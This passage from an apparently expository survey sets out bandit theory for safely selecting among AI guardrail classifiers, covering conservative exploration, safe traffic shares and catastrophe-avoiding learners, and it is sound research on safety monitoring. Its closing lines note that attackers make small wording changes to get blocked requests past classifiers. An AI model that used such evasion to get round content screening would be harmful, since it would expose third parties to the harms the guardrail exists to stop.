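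In the drug data, the choice of limit also makes a large difference. The 150 mg dose had an infection rate of 20.9%. At a limit of 20%, Chen and colleagues expected to need about 100,000 rounds before this dose accounted for less than a third of uses. At 19%, the dose is easier to rule out, but the bound still allows more than ten times as many unsafe uses as at 21%. An operator should therefore estimate how close its candidates are to a limit before adopting it.

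### Discarding unsafe candidates for good

The doubly optimistic rule keeps returning to unsafe candidates to avoid excluding the best safe one by mistake. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) allows a small chance of that mistake. In return, the expected number of unsafe uses, which the paper calls exposure, stays below a fixed value however long the selector runs.

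The simplest algorithm permanently discards an option the first time it causes harm. An option that causes harm with probability ν per use lasts 1/ν uses on average, so the expected number of uses of unsafe options is at most the sum of 1/ν over those options. This rule can't work if ordinary guardrail misses count as harm, because OLMo would last about 37 requests, Qwen 77 and Gemma 267, and then no classifier would be left.

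If the operator tolerates some harm, the selector runs a sequential test on each candidate. The operator chooses a slack η and a failure tolerance β (ε and α in the original). The test compares the hypothesis that the candidate's harm rate is τ with the hypothesis that it is τ − η. After each labelled request, the selector divides the probability of the outcome under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to the candidate's score. It permanently discards the candidate when the score reaches log(1/β).

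With a limit of 0.01 and a slack of 0.002, every miss adds about 0.223 to the score and every other outcome subtracts about 0.002. At a failure tolerance of 5%, the selector discards a candidate when its score reaches 3.0. OLMo would reach that score after about 750 requests and 20 misses on average, and Qwen after about 3,400 requests and 45 misses. The doubly optimistic rule allows Qwen nearly ten times as many. Castellano and colleagues' general bound is looser:

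Expected uses of an unsafe candidate ≤ 1 + log(1/β) / d(τ‖τ − η)

This comes to about 12,800 per candidate here, because it also covers candidates only just over the limit.

The test can also discard safe candidates. A candidate with a harm rate of at most 0.008 has no more than a 5% chance of being discarded, and for Gemma the chance is below one in a million. The 5% limit does not apply to harm rates between 0.008 and 0.01. A candidate with a harm rate of 0.0095 is safe, but its score tends to rise, so the test will eventually discard it. Castellano and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with 1,000 options, about half of them unsafe, where larger values of β reduced exposure but discarded more safe options.

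*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020), an earlier version of this work, explains that detecting an unsafe option takes finite time because the learner doesn't need to estimate its exact harm rate. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' lower bound, which applies only to selectors with low regret in every case. If a selector has a fixed 5% chance of permanently discarding the best safe candidate, its expected regret grows linearly. To prevent that, β would have to shrink roughly like 1/T, which would turn log(1/β) back into log T. Over a million requests, an operator may still prefer a small chance of losing a useful classifier to hundreds of additional misses.

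### The cost of trying every unsafe candidate

Both approaches treat a candidate as safe until the evidence shows otherwise. The selector will therefore try every unsafe candidate that might let more benign requests through, and each added candidate can increase the harm. Ten candidates like Qwen would cause about 4,200 misses under the doubly optimistic rule before the selector had ruled them all out. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unsafe options requires using them.

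Some testing of unsafe options is unavoidable. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies how to find the best option that meets a set of safety requirements in as few tests as possible. In each test, the learner measures either an option's performance or one of its safety properties. It can reject a weaker option on performance alone. But if an unsafe option performs better than the best safe one, as OLMo and Qwen both do, the learner has to test its safety. The number of tests required grows with the inverse square of the amount by which the option exceeds the safety limit.

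Chen and colleagues' lower bound assumes that the selector learns about a candidate's harm rate only by putting the candidate in charge. An operator that can test candidates in another way can avoid some of the harm from using unsafe ones. In Cai and Kandasamy's main example, drug discovery, scientists can measure toxicity and potency in separate experiments.

*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* defends optimism on the grounds that many real systems can tolerate small violations. A slightly larger drop in a patient's organ-function score, for example, has almost the same effect on health. A limit on average harm also allows some harm from safe options. This is a reasonable defence of trying a guardrail with a harm rate of 0.0105, but a much weaker one for trying OLMo, which misses nearly three times as many harmful requests as the limit allows. Chen and colleagues' clinical example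 supports accepting some extra nausea in a few patients to find a better drug for everyone, but those patients agreed to take part in a trial, unlike the victim of a scam that a guardrail missed.

The alternative is to enforce the limit from the first request. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soft limits, under which the total excess harm must grow more slowly than T, from hard limits, which the learner must meet in every round with high probability. To meet a hard limit, the selector must be pessimistic about harm, using a candidate only if the upper confidence bound on its harm rate is within the limit. With no data, that bound is 1 for every candidate, which is why Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" when the limit applies from the first round. Even Gemma, whose harm rate is less than half the limit,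 would need about 5,300 labelled requests before its upper bound fell to 0.01 at the confidence level used in the running example. A pessimistic selector could not collect those labels by using Gemma, so it needs evidence that its first candidate is safe before it starts.

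## Exploring from a trusted default classifier

A pessimistic selector needs a candidate known to be safe before it can start. Most operators have one, because they already screen their traffic with a guardrail and know roughly how it performs. The selector can use this default classifier for most requests and try other candidates on the rest.

### Performance relative to the default

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They therefore compare the selector's total reward with what the default would have earned. After every request t, the selector must satisfy

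μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

Here μ(s) is the expected reward of the candidate that handled request s, μ₀ is the default's expected reward, and α is the allowed shortfall. The left side minus the right side is the selector's budget, which must never fall below zero.

Every request that the default handles adds αμ₀ to the budget, which is 0.05 when the default reward μ₀ is 0.5 and the allowed shortfall α is 10%. A candidate with no record might earn no reward, so its first trial could use up (1 − α)μ₀, or 0.45. Nine default requests add enough to the budget for one such trial, so at the start one request in ten can go to an unknown candidate. This initial share equals α for any default reward.

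### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a budget check to an ordinary confidence-bound rule. For each request, it does the following:

1. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's expected reward. The lower bound is never below zero.
2. It proposes the candidate with the highest upper bound.
3. It calculates a pessimistic budget, in which every past use of a candidate counts at that candidate's current lower bound, and so does the proposed use.
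4. If this budget is at least zero, it uses the proposed candidate. Otherwise it uses the default.

Because the third step applies current bounds to past uses, a good candidate eventually restores the budget that its early trials used up. Suppose the default earns 0.5, α is 10%, and the selector tries a single candidate that earns 0.6. With the paper's simplest confidence bounds and a 5% failure probability, the candidate's lower bound stays at zero for about its first 90 uses, and each of those uses takes the full 0.45 from the budget. The total deduction peaks at about 73 after roughly 640 uses, and the default has to handle about 1,500 requests to cover it. After about 2,300 uses, the candidate's lower bound reaches 0.45, the total deduction returns to zero, and further uses add to the budget.

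The algorithm could also fall back on whichever candidate has the highest lower bound, which may by then be better than the default. Wu and colleagues recommend this in practice, although they expect it to improve regret by at most a constant factor.

### What the constraint adds to regret

With K candidates besides the default, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at all times with high probability, and its regret is at most

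Regret(T) ≤ C · [√(K · T · log T) + K · (log T)/(α · μ₀)]

The first term is the usual bound for a confidence-bound rule, and the second is the penalty for protecting the default's performance. Halving the allowed shortfall doubles the penalty but leaves the first term unchanged. In a more detailed version of the bound, the penalty is small when the default is nearly as good as the best candidate, because falling back on it then loses little.

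The penalty is only an added term because the selector falls back on the default a limited number of times. At the last fallback, the pessimistic budget must be too small, so the default's contributions of αμ₀ per request can't yet cover what the other candidates have used up. Each candidate can use up only a limited amount, because the selector stops proposing a weak candidate after on the order of log T uses, and the amount a good candidate has used up shrinks as its lower bound rises. Dividing the sum of these amounts by αμ₀ gives the limit on the number of fallbacks.

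A simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, uses only the default until the budget could cover the worst regret an ordinary bandit algorithm might incur, then runs that algorithm without further checks. This multiplies the usual regret bound by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. With two candidates, a million requests and all unspecified constants set to one, BudgetFirst would use the default for about the first 67,000 requests. The corresponding penalty for Conservative UCB is about 550.

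Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm that always keeps the required share of the default's reward, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of the order of √(K · T) or K/(αμ₀), whichever is larger. This lower bound matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors, and it holds even if the algorithm has to meet the constraint only at the end of the run. In their simulations, an algorithm that protected only the final total had low regret but violated the constraint early on, when it did most of its exploring.

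*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of the extra regret, for learners that compare two options at a time. In its simulations of 10,000 rounds, one constrained method had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart and never fell below 99.1% of the default's total. Always using the default led to 3.5 times the constrained method's regret.

### When the default's performance is uncertain

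If the operator doesn't know the default's reward exactly, Conservative UCB can estimate it too. It uses an upper bound on the default's reward to calculate the minimum total reward the selector must achieve, and the form of the regret bound stays the same. In practice, though, comparing a pessimistic estimate of another classifier with an optimistic estimate of the default can make the selector far too cautious.

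Suppose a candidate is identical to the default, and their common reward is estimated to be between 0.4 and 0.6. With α at 10%, a trial then adds at least 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the budget. Bounding the two rewards separately gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the trial is wrongly counted as using up budget. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by putting a confidence bound directly on the difference between the candidate's reward and the required share of the default's. The method also recalculates the total for all past decisions as evidence arrives, and keeps the old total if it was higher.

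Cheng simulated 200 requests, each with 32 candidates, after 20 earlier observations. When those observations covered varied options, a method that re-valued past decisions but used separate bounds fell back on the default for 81.6% of requests, compared with 0.5% for Cheng's full method. When the earlier observations came only from the default, these rates rose to 83.8% and 12.1%. All the constrained methods met the requirement in every run.

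The simulation assumes that reward is a linear function of features shared by all options, so one observation provides information about many of them. Classifiers with separate records share much less information, so the improvement is likely to be smaller. Cheng also notes that the study doesn't establish how well the method works when conditions change.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) points out that Conservative UCB can also fall back to the default needlessly because it considers only its first choice and the default. If the first choice fails the budget check, another candidate may still pass and provide useful information.

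### What good past performance pays for

For a guardrail, the meaning of "10% worse than the default" depends on what counts as reward. If the reward is 1 whenever a request causes no miss, Gemma earns 0.996 per request in the running example. Allowing a 10% shortfall lowers the requirement to 0.897. Because 95% of requests are benign, a classifier that blocks nothing earns 0.95, so the constraint would never rule it out.

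It is better to measure reward by the number of harmful requests caught. Gemma catches 46.25 per 1,000 requests and misses 3.75. Allowing a 10% shortfall from Gemma's catches permits 4.6 more misses, which more than doubles the harm. A 13.5% shortfall corresponds to an average harm rate of 0.01, the limit used so far. But if caught requests are the only reward, Gemma is already the best of the three, so there is no reason to explore. The operator would have to choose candidates by one measure and track the budget with another, and Wu and colleagues' regret bound doesn't cover that.

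The constraint also lets the selector save up allowed misses and use them later. Suppose Gemma handles the first million requests and α is 13.5%. Gemma causes 6,250 fewer misses than the constraint allows. The selector could then use a classifier that blocks nothing for about 156,000 requests in a row, letting through about 7,800 harmful ones, without violating the constraint. Conservative UCB would normally abandon such a classifier much sooner, but it needs timely labels to do so. If misses took a month to come to light, the constraint wouldn't prevent a large number of them during that month.

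According to *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023), the vast majority of conservative methods run the default early to build a budget that they use for exploration later. That suits a company protecting its revenue, since last month's income can pay this month's bills, but a budget built earlier doesn't help people harmed by later misses.

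The constraint alone would also let the selector earn 10% less than the default forever. A regret bound rules this out in the long run, but it accounts for harm only if the reward does. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the fixed fraction with a limit on the total expected loss relative to the default that grows only logarithmically with the number of requests. In the example with a default reward of 0.5, a 10% shortfall adds up to 50,000 over a million requests. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so even with a large constant the new limit would be much stricter. However, the method learns partly from a default that already covers the available options, and a single guardrail handling all traffic provides no data about the others.

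### Limits that hold on every request

Under stage-wise constraints, good performance in earlier rounds cannot offset a worse round later. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), for example, requires the expected reward in each round to be at least (1 − α) times the default's.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) presents Safe-LUCB, an algorithm for limits of this kind. It chooses from a continuous range of actions, with loss and harm both depending linearly on the action. In the first phase, it picks random actions from a small region known from the start to be safe. In the second, it uses the resulting estimates to find other actions that are safe under every plausible value of the unknown parameters, and picks the most promising of these.

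If the best safe action is some way below the safety limit, and the learner knows the margin, regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. If that action is exactly at the limit, the regret bound grows like T^(2/3), because a cautious estimate of the safe region can exclude the best action for a long time. Over a million rounds, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

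*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) presents SEGE, an algorithm that starts from a default action whose reward has a known lower bound. It explores by mixing a safe action with a random one, keeping the random share small enough that the expected reward can't fall below a safety threshold. As it learns, it finds better safe actions to explore from. It uses the action that currently looks best only when that action's lower confidence bound is above the threshold. Its expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T · log T.

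In the paper's simulation, the threshold was 80% of the default's reward. A linear version of Conservative UCB fell below it early in the run, which its cumulative budget allows. SEGE stayed above it in all 250 runs, but its regret grew faster at first. If the threshold is (1 − α) times the default's reward and the confidence levels are suitable, SEGE also satisfies the cumulative constraint.

### Safe traffic shares

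These algorithms can't choose among separate classifiers, because they rely on taking a small step away from a safe action. A doctor can give a patient 90% of the usual treatment mixed with 10% of a new one, and learn something about the new treatment from the result. Averaging two classifiers' scores creates a third classifier, whose miss rate needn't lie between theirs. Pacchiano and colleagues explain that when the options are unrelated, using the safe one provides no information about the others' harm rates. The selector can learn about OLMo only by using it, which may break the limit.

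Random assignment gets round this. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, apply the limit to the expected harm of the mix from which the selector draws, instead of the harm rate of the option it happens to draw. If the default has a harm rate of ν₀ and the new candidate's harm rate is at most u, the candidate can receive a share s of traffic as long as (1 − s)ν₀ + su ≤ τ. The largest safe share is therefore

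s = (τ − ν₀)/(u − ν₀)

In the running example, Gemma is the default, with a harm rate of 0.00375, and the limit is 0.01. At worst, an unknown candidate misses every harmful case, which at 5% prevalence gives a harm rate of 0.05. The candidate can therefore receive up to 0.00625/0.04625, or 13.5%, of traffic. Several unknown candidates would have to split this share.

The safe share depends on what the operator knows about its traffic and its default. If it has no upper limit on prevalence, it must assume that every request could be harmful, and the safe share falls to 0.6%. If the true prevalence is 7%, the safe share is 7.3%, and an operator that still used 13.5% could have a harm rate of 0.014. If the operator can show only that Gemma's harm rate is below 0.006, the safe share is 9.1%. Even showing that would take about 28,000 labelled requests at the confidence level used earlier.

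As labels accumulate, the upper bound on the candidate's harm rate falls, and the candidate's share can grow. The table shows this for Qwen at the same confidence level, assuming misses occur at their expected rate.

| Labelled requests handled by Qwen | Upper bound on its harm rate | Largest safe share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.023 | 32% |
| 20,000 | 0.018 | 45% |
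| Harm rate known exactly | 0.013 | 67% |

If reviewers label every request, collecting the first 1,000 labeled requests for Qwen takes about 7,200 total requests. If they labeled only 5%, it would take about 144,000.

Giving a classifier only a share of the traffic slows the harm from a trial but doesn't reduce the number of uses needed to identify a bad candidate. By the earlier estimate, ruling out OLMo takes about 1,400 labelled uses and 37 misses. The doubly optimistic rule would reach that point almost immediately, while a 13.5% share would take about 10,000 requests. Spreading the same 37 misses over more requests gives an operator time to notice a serious problem and end the trial.

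Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for a finite set of options finds each option's share by solving a small linear program for each request. It computes upper confidence bounds on every option's reward and harm rate, then chooses the mix with the highest reward bound among those whose harm bound is within the limit. The best mix never needs more than two options.

Caution about harm creates a difficulty for the regret proof, because it can exclude the best mix. To compensate, the algorithm enlarges the uncertainty bonus on rewards by a factor of

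1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − ν₀)

where r₀ is the default's reward. With benign requests let through as the reward, r₀ is 0.692 for Gemma and the factor is about 100. The regret bound contains the same factor. For a million requests, three options and a 5% failure probability, it comes to about 5.5 million, so it guarantees nothing about regret. The harm limit still holds with high probability from the first request.

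Part of this penalty is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for some harm rates and rewards of the other options, every algorithm has regret of at least (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − ν₀)²). In the example, that is about 380 blocked benign requests. The gap between 380 and 5.5 million leaves an operator with little idea of what to expect, but both figures rise as the default's harm rate approaches the limit, so exploration is easier when that rate is well below it.

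*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same approach to tasks with several steps. It mixes an exploratory policy with a safe default, using pessimistic estimates of harm so that every constraint holds in every episode. Once the exploratory policy is safe by itself under those estimates, it can run without the default.

The limit holds only on average over the random assignment. If the new candidate blocks nothing and receives 13.5% of traffic, a harmful request has a 20% chance of getting through, compared with 7.5% under Gemma alone. Every request faces the same odds before assignment, but those sent to the new candidate get no screening. Like a total budget, the limit also allows the selector to keep using an unsafe candidate. An operator that wants to split traffic randomly only during trials could also drop any candidate whose lower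 confidence bound on harm exceeds the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues' regret bound wouldn't cover that rule, because the bound compares the selector with the best mix of classifiers.

### Protecting each person served

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, start from the idea that each round serves a different person, who shouldn't be made worse off to benefit later people. They require the expected reward in every round to be at least that of a known safe option. The expectation averages over both the random assignment and the learner's current beliefs about the options.

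The learner can try an option with a lower expected reward than the safe one only by mixing it with an option whose expected reward is higher. If the safe option's reward is set to zero, the better option has an expected reward of a, and the worse one has −b, then the worse one can receive a share of up to a/(a + b). Suppose a guardrail's operator expects candidate A to cause one fewer miss per 1,000 requests than the default, and candidate B to cause two more. The selector can send a third of requests to B and the rest to A, which keeps the expected harm per request the same as under the default.

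The order in which the learner tries options affects how many it can try. In one of Bahar and colleagues' examples, the learner expects rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2 from four options. If it tries the two promising ones first and both turn out to be worse than the safe option, it can no longer offset the expected loss from trying the others and must use the safe option forever. It does better if it combines a promising option with an unpromising one from the start. Under an assumption about how the beliefs about the unpromising options compare, the best long-run policy is to pair any promising option with the least unpromising one that remains. Once an option proves better than the safe one, the learner can use its higher reward to offset trials of all the rest.

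These results assume that a single use reveals an option's reward exactly. One request reveals very little about a classifier's miss rate, so the planning result doesn't apply directly. Bahar and colleagues note that the safety definition does extend to noisy rewards.

That definition can allow larger trials than a worst-case bound. If the operator considers every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, a new candidate's expected harm rate at 5% prevalence is 0.025. With Gemma as the default and a limit of 0.01, the candidate can receive 29% of traffic, compared with 13.5% under the worst-case bound.

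The larger share is safe only on average, given the operator's beliefs. Suppose the operator believes there is an 85% chance that a candidate has a harm rate of 0.002 and a 15% chance that a fault makes it block nothing. Its expected harm rate is 0.0092, which is within the limit, so the rule would let it handle all traffic immediately. If the fault is real, the harm rate will be five times the limit. Bahar and colleagues suggest that a constraint could account for risk as well as the average, for example by giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

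In Bahar and colleagues' model, the rule protects the person served, who bears the risk. With a guardrail, a third party often bears it instead, so the operator would have to define the reward by the harm to that third party.

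## When a single missed harm cannot be undone

All the regret guarantees so far assume that a miss does limited harm. If the loss on any request is at most λ, then 1,000 bad early decisions lose at most 1,000λ in total, and that loss averaged over all requests shrinks towards zero as traffic accumulates. The selector can therefore try any classifier, because later good decisions will outweigh the bad ones. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that this argument only requires the expected loss from each trial to be bounded, so individual losses can vary widely.

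The argument fails when one miss can do damage that later screening cannot offset, for example by helping someone release a dangerous pathogen. The regret bounds that weight harm by λ grow with λ, so they guarantee nothing if λ has no upper limit. Limiting each classifier to a safe share of traffic has the same weakness, because an unknown classifier's share falls to zero as the worst possible harm per request grows.

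### Heaven or Hell

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical work on general-purpose agents, describes an agent whose first action sends it either to "heaven", where it earns 1 in every round, or to "hell", where it always earns 0. There are two possible environments, and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, because it gets no evidence until after the first action, when it is too late to change the outcome. If it tosses a coin, it loses half of the achievable reward on average, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

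Some definitions of success hide this problem. The same work suggests counting the fatal first action as only one wrong decision, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they end up. An agent in hell meets this standard because nothing it does there makes any difference.

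Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to meet the standard in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Assuming near-perfect reward cannot continue forever, the agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction, which they regard as incapacitation. One of the agents they discuss uses Thompson sampling over models of the whole world. A selector among classifiers is far simpler, but ordinary bandit regret has a similar gap, since it compares candidates on the same stream of requests and ignores any lasting damage from earlier misses.

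### One careless trial

Liaw and Plaut give the agent a safe option. In each round it sees an input x and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits, which means following a policy trained in advance. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They represent inputs as points in a space with n dimensions, where distance from the origin, written ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar an input is. They also assume that:

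- committing earns a positive reward at the origin, so the policy works on the most familiar inputs;
- the reward for committing is smooth, so moving an input by a distance s changes it by at most L · s;
- abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned.

Regret is the shortfall against an agent that commits exactly when committing earns more than 0.

The first result is that an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, so the policy does steadily worse as inputs become less familiar. The first round then adds at least L‖x‖ − 1 to the regret. If the expected value of ‖x‖ is infinite, the expected regret is also infinite, whatever the algorithm does afterwards.

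The average distance can be infinite even when every input is a finite distance away. Suppose half of the inputs are at distance 1, a quarter at distance 2, an eighth at distance 4, and so on. Each group adds 1/2 to the average, and there are infinitely many groups. The result also applies to an algorithm that commits with some fixed probability, or that abstains for a fixed number of rounds before its first trial. Standard bandit algorithms that start by trying every option once are therefore unsafe under these conditions.

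The second result shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input is at distance T, the number of rounds. Committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − LT every time, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by committing. If it ever commits, it has a 50% chance of losing LT − 1 in that round, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has a 50% chance of missing a reward of 1 in all T rounds, so its expected regret is at least T/2. Either way, expected regret grows linearly with T.

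### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only where a mistake would be tolerable:

1. It draws a trusted region of radius log T around the origin and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward for committing in each cube.
3. Within the region, it commits unless even an optimistic estimate of the reward in that cube is below zero.

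Because the reward is smooth, a single decision inside the region can't lose much more than L · log T, so ordinary exploration works there. Smaller cubes would separate good inputs from bad ones more precisely, but the algorithm would have more cubes to test. The chosen size balances these two costs and gives the bound

Regret(T) ≤ C · [(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (log T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ log T)]

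Here σ² measures the noise in the rewards, and P(‖x‖ ≥ log T) is the share of inputs outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution of inputs, that share shrinks as T grows, so regret is sublinear.

Simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds suggest that this caution is worthwhile when extremely unfamiliar inputs are common and the policy fails on them. Under those conditions, a standard confidence-bound algorithm had very large regret, while the cautious one learned where to commit. The standard algorithm did well when such inputs were rare, even if the policy performed badly on them.

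The bound is too loose to be reassuring at realistic scales. For a million requests, with C and L + σ² both set to one, its first term is about 1.9 million even in one dimension, while always abstaining has a regret of at most one million. In ten dimensions, the trusted region contains about 6 × 10¹⁶ cubes. Unless requests cluster tightly, almost every request will fall in a cube the algorithm has never tested, and the algorithm commits in every such cube. Its safety then depends almost entirely on the boundary of the trusted region.

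Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every case. A loss of T is irreparable in a run of T rounds, but it would average out over a much longer run.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it if someone else already knows what that action does. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. But it relies on Bayesian beliefs about every environment it considers possible, which are usually impractical to compute.

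Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a method that doesn't need such beliefs. The payoff pₜ in round t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

P(no catastrophe) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

Multiplying the payoffs from each round makes small risks accumulate instead of averaging away. If each request carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the average payoff is 99.99%, but the chance of getting through 100,000 requests without a catastrophe is only about 1 in 22,000. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this total regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas ordinary bandit theory requires only the average regret per round to do so.

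The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. When the agent asks the mentor, it learns only what the mentor would do. To use that answer for other inputs, it assumes local generalisation, which means that applying the mentor's answer for one input to another input at distance s lowers the payoff by at most L · s.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, its regret in the worst case approaches 1, the highest possible value, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

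The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million requests and 1,000 questions to the mentor, with L set to 1. Even if the agent asks all its questions at the start, it has to guess in 9,000 sections and chooses the risky action about 450,000 times. Each of those choices has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. Over all of them, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

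The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity, also used for apple tasting, is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner. Another is VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that policies in the class can label in every possible way. When Plaut and colleagues use VC dimension, they also assume that the inputs are not too concentrated on particular values.

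The algorithm gives each policy a weight, which it lowers when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn at random according to these weights. It asks the mentor for help in a small random share of rounds, and also whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action for any similar input. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Ignoring logarithms and constants, regret over T rounds falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests for help grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so both regret and the share of rounds with requests approach zero as T grows.

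Regret is measured against the mentor, so the guarantee protects against harm only as well as the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

### When mistakes change later situations

That model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so regret leaves out any harm that an action does by leading to worse inputs later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) includes that harm. The agent's actions determine its later situations, some of which it can never leave, and it must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Regret compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. If the agent gets stuck where rewards are low while the mentor reaches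 a situation where they stay high, the agent's regret grows in every later round.

The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor does and the loss from choosing worse actions in those situations. Any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe can limit both. If its total extra risk of catastrophe is at most R under every payoff function the assumptions allow, then its regret in the larger problem is at most (T + 1) · R. R shrinks as T grows, so regret is sublinear in T. Both regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms and constants.

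The table shows what these rates give for a million requests, calculated without logarithms or constants.

| Dimensions | Cautious abstention: regret | Avoiding catastrophe: regret (maximum 1) | Avoiding catastrophe: questions | Irreversible dynamics: regret and questions, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 316,000 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 873,000 | 0.93 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

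Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions. With that many, the bounds don't rule out an agent asking about nearly every request and still doing almost as badly as possible. Real traffic may vary in far fewer ways than its representation allows, but an operator would have to confirm this for its own traffic.

### Applying these results to guardrails

None of these works proves anything about choosing among classifiers. Liaw and Plaut's agent either commits to a single policy or abstains, and the agents with mentors learn to imitate the mentor. In a guardrail, committing could mean letting the selector's live candidate decide, and abstaining could mean blocking the request. The mentor would be a human reviewer, who would have to decide before the answer goes out rather than label requests afterwards. If 1% of a million requests looked unfamiliar, 10,000 requests would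 have to wait for a reviewer.

Using the strictest candidate instead of blocking would annoy fewer users, but it isn't safe in the sense the theory requires, because Gemma, the strictest of the three in the running example, still misses 7.5% of harmful items.

Blocking a request can also do harm. Liaw and Plaut's regret includes the benefit lost by abstaining, up to 1 per request. That is enough to represent an ordinary false alarm, but not the harm of blocking a parent who asks what to do after a child has swallowed a cleaning product. If both blocking and answering can cause irreparable harm, the operator has no safe option and faces Heaven or Hell again.

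Recent theory gives some idea of how much ordinary traffic a cautious learner has to turn away. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of ordinary inputs to which an opponent can add any number of others. The learner classifies each input or abstains. Abstaining counts as an error on ordinary inputs but not on the opponent's, and the learner never finds out which are which. The paper assumes that some rule in a class of VC dimension d always gives the right label, but it doesn't assume smoothness.

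If the learner doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs, and the opponent chooses its additions in advance, the learner can limit mistakes to the order of T^α and abstentions on ordinary inputs to the order of d · T^(1−α). The operator can choose any α from 0 up to but not including 1, and no learner can improve on this trade-off in general. With a million requests, and d and the constants set to one, the operator could have about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions on ordinary requests. Reducing mistakes to about 32 would mean abstaining on roughly 32,000 ordinary requests.

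*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows labels that no rule fits perfectly and an opponent that reacts to the learner. When the two errors are balanced, each grows like T^(2/3) over T requests, or about 10,000 in a million. Only mistakes beyond those the best rule would make are counted. In both papers every mistake counts as one, so neither covers a catastrophic miss. They do show that caution can have large drawbacks even when each mistake does limited harm.

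Smoothness is the hardest assumption to defend for text. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, and attackers look for small changes that get a blocked request through. Classifiers' outputs can also change abruptly after a minor edit, as OLMo's did when Hu swapped the answer letters in its prompt.

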